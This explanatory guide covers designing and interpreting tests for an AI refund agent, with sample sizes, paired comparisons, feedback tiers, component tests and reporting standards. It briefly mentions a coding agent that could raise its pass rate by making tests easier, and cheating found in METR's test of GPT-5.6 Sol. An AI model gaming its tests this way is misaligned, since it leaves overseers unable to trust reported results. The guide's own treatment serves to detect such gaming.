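Suppose the new version completes 9% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4% that the old one completes. Then d is 13%, and about 400 tasks are enough to detect the 5-point gain. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be 29% and the shop would again need 900. Two versions of one agent usually fail many of the same tasks, so pairing should reduce the number of tasks needed.

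Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one, for the same reason. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With m tasks and K trials of each, the number of equivalent independent trials is

mK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports a ρ of 27% to 31% for task completion. For 100 tasks and a ρ of 30%, the formula gives:

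| Trials per task | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 188 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 309 |

Repeating these 100 tasks can never make them worth more than 333 independent trials. The same limit applies to comparisons between versions, although ρ then describes how much the difference between versions varies from task to task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 tasks and 13 repeats of each. Its 468 pairs of results were worth between 38 and 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure.

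Repeated runs are more useful when the question is about one fixed set of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs can establish which agent is better at these 500 tasks, but leave more doubt about which is better at other tasks.

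Repeating a test also helps identify lucky results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a five-task test in which one configuration led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, helped by a lead of 0.3 on a single task. When she ran each configuration three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak advises developers to set, before the test, the smallest difference that would change their decision. Developers who wouldn't act on a gain of one percentage point don't need to pay for a test that can detect it.

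Some published cost estimates assume more testing than a team may need. Bhardwaj estimates that one check for a 10-point decline takes about 100 trials in each of 50 scenarios, which costs $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per trial. That is enough trials to judge each scenario separately. A team that needs only an overall rate can combine the scenarios and run far fewer. The cost per trial also varies greatly between agents, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost about 3 cents each.

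Sequential testing can further reduce the number of trials. After each trial, a program checks whether the evidence is already strong enough to stop, using limits that account for the repeated checks. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number by 78%.

### Following an outdated policy through the tests

Suppose the shop starts requiring human approval for refunds over $50, instead of over $100. Somebody updates the policy handbook, but the agent's search still returns the old page. The $60 refund for the headphones now needs approval, but the agent pays it without asking.

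The refund-decision test misses this fault because the testers supply the policy by hand. The search test can miss it too, because recall is 100% when the agent finds the page about approvals, even if that page is out of date. To find the fault at this level, the shop needs to check that the returned page is the current version. This check needs no model, so the shop can run it after every change.

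The gate on approvals finds the fault if it includes requests between $50 and $100. If the smallest request in the gate is still $101, the agent asks for approval every time and passes.

Suppose 24 of the 200 tasks in the nightly conversations involve refunds between $50 and $100. The agent used to complete 80% of all tasks and now fails all 24, so its score drops to about 70%. The score doesn't identify the cause, but the newly failed tasks all involve refunds in that range. The developers can rerun them with the current page supplied by hand. If the agent then asks for approval, its decision step works and the fault is in the search.

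Meanwhile, the agent still handles refunds below $50 and above $100 correctly with the old page, so its other results can look reassuring. This illustrates Badagi and colleagues' point that a correct answer doesn't confirm that the search worked.

All three kinds of test will miss the fault if the testers took their expected results from the old handbook page, because the graders will then accept the unapproved $60 payment. The error may go unnoticed until an accountant finds it. To avoid this, the graders could use a separate list of current limits, kept by the finance team, instead of the handbook that the agent reads.

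### Three tiers of feedback

Gorinova and colleagues group feedback on coding agents into three tiers according to its speed, its scope and how far developers can trust it. The refund agent has similar sources of feedback:

| Tier | Delay | For a coding agent | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Seconds to minutes | Unit tests and automatic code checks | Code checks and component tests |
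| Middle loop | Minutes to hours | Code review, simulations and scoring by a model | Nightly conversations and staff review of transcripts |
| Outer loop | Days to weeks | Accepted and reverted changes, incidents and customer feedback | Disputed refunds, complaints and repeat contacts |

The outer loop is closest to what the shop cares about, but it is too slow to guide individual changes, and its results have many causes. For example, complaints may rise in January because more people return gifts. Gorinova and colleagues therefore use the outer loop's results to decide which of the faster results to trust.

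The shop could record each version's test scores and compare them with the share of customers who contact it again within a week. If versions with more accurate refund decisions consistently have fewer repeat contacts, but versions with higher politeness scores do not, the developers have a reason to work on accuracy first and to reconsider how they measure politeness.

To rule out seasonal effects, the shop can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to one of two versions over the same period. Anthropic says this can take days or weeks and requires enough traffic. By Miller's formula, detecting a fall in disputed refunds from 2% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 customers per version.

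The shop can also compare the number of regressions that its tests catch with the number that appear in production, as Anthropic's teaching material recommends. If the tests catch most payment faults but customers discover most policy faults, the policy tests need work.

Gorinova and colleagues also distinguish feedback that an agent can change from feedback that it can't. If the shop uses a coding agent to maintain its tests, the pass rate could rise because the agent has made the tests easier. Complaints and disputed refunds are harder for that agent to influence, so the shop can use them to check the tests.

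### Retiring a component test

A component test can stop predicting whole-task results when a better model no longer needs the component. For example, an Anthropic harness for building complete applications divided the work into "sprints" of one feature each. An engineer first removed many parts at once, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Anthropic then removed one part at a time. With the model Opus 4.6, the harness did not need sprints, but without its planner it produced applications with fewer features.

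That evidence comes from one engineer's judgement of a small number of builds. The shop can use the same approach with more trials:

1. Check whether recent versions of the agent still differ on the component test. If they all score close to 100%, keep it only as a regression test.
2. Otherwise, make the component worse on purpose, for example by hiding a fifth of the passages from the policy search, and run the 400 paired tasks. If completion falls with the component score, keep the test.
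3. If completion doesn't fall, remove the component completely and run the tasks and the gates again.
4. If the results are still no worse, retire both the component and its test. If they are worse, the component matters but the test measures the wrong thing, so rewrite the test.

A result of "no worse" can miss a small loss. With 400 tasks, the shop can reliably detect a loss of 5 points, but a component that contributes 2 points could easily seem useless. Detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,500 paired tasks if the versions still disagree on 13% of them. The shop should also keep tests for rare, serious failures even if those tests don't predict completion, because a component that prevents one stolen refund in 500 conversations hardly changes the completion rate.

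### Are whole-task tests enough?

The main reason to test only complete tasks is that customers care about the outcome, such as whether a refund arrives, rather than the agent's search score. Component scores can also mislead, as they did in the Dialpad study of support agents. Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works and other records found that improving one part of a coding agent often fails to improve its results on complete tasks.

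Component tests can also keep developers working on an outdated design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic therefore added resets to its harness, which cleared the text and passed the important information to a fresh agent. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Opus 4.5 didn't finish early in this way, and the resets became "dead weight". Scores on a test of how well each reset preserved information could have kept improving even though the agent no longer needed resets. Running whole tasks with and without resets would have shown that they were unnecessary.

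People who favour whole-task tests can add that reading transcripts lets developers diagnose failures without component tests. Reading transcripts works well when an agent fails often and for obvious reasons, but it is less reliable for long tasks, where the faulty step is hard to find even with automatic methods.

Gorinova and colleagues want component measures alongside whole-task scores, and they point out that software engineers faced the same choice and kept both unit tests and integration tests. They answer the objection that component tests cost too much by arguing that crediting the wrong change with an improvement costs more. They give no figures for this, but the refund agent's budget supports part of their case, since its 150 component cases cost $1.50, the price of three conversations.

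Rare failures are another reason to use more than one kind of test. A representative set of 400 conversations may include only one fraud attempt, so the plan includes separate tests for fraud.

Experiments like those used to decide whether to retire a component test could settle many of these disagreements. The right balance of tests also depends on the product's stage of development and how serious a failure would be.

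For an early prototype, it is better to use mostly whole-task tests. The design may change every week, so component tests would go out of date almost immediately. Improvements also tend to be large, and by Miller's formula, about 20 trials per version are enough to tell a 40% success rate from 80%. This is why Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough at the start.

A mature product needs both component tests and whole-task tests. Its remaining improvements are small, which makes whole-task tests expensive, and several people may change different parts in the same week. Component tests can narrow down the cause of a decline, while the paired whole-task test shows whether the new version is good enough to release.

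In high-stakes use, gates should come first. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to set acceptance criteria for safety and compliance and run complete workflows in a copy of the production environment. They also recommend deciding which actions need human approval and how to undo a release. Component tests are especially valuable when a full test would be dangerous, as with some cyberattack tests.

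### What a published result should state

A published score should come with enough detail for readers to judge what produced it and how much of it could be luck. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* adds that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or misjudge uncertainty.

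The shop's report on a new version might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, and how much reasoning it may use |
| Harness | Version number, prompts, tools and retry rules |
| Budget | At most 30 turns, 10 minutes and $1 per conversation |
| Tasks and trials | Version 7 of the task set; 400 tasks, one trial of each with both versions |
| Completion | New version 85%, old version 81%; difference +4 points, 95% interval +0.5 to +7.5 |
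| Gates | No unauthorised refunds in 600 fraud attempts or in 300 requests above the approval limit |
| Failures found | 60 failed tasks: 35 wrong decisions, 15 unanswered questions and 10 disputed verdicts |

If the shop repeats tasks, it should report the number of tasks separately from the number of trials, and calculate the interval from each task's average, as Miller advises. It should also report how many versions it tried. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes corrections for multiple comparisons.

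Gorinova and colleagues would also require at least one result from a test that changes something other than the model, such as the harness. Readers could then estimate how much of a lead would remain in a different set-up. The list of failures should include any cheating that reviewers found and explain how the shop counted it, because this choice can change the result greatly, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.
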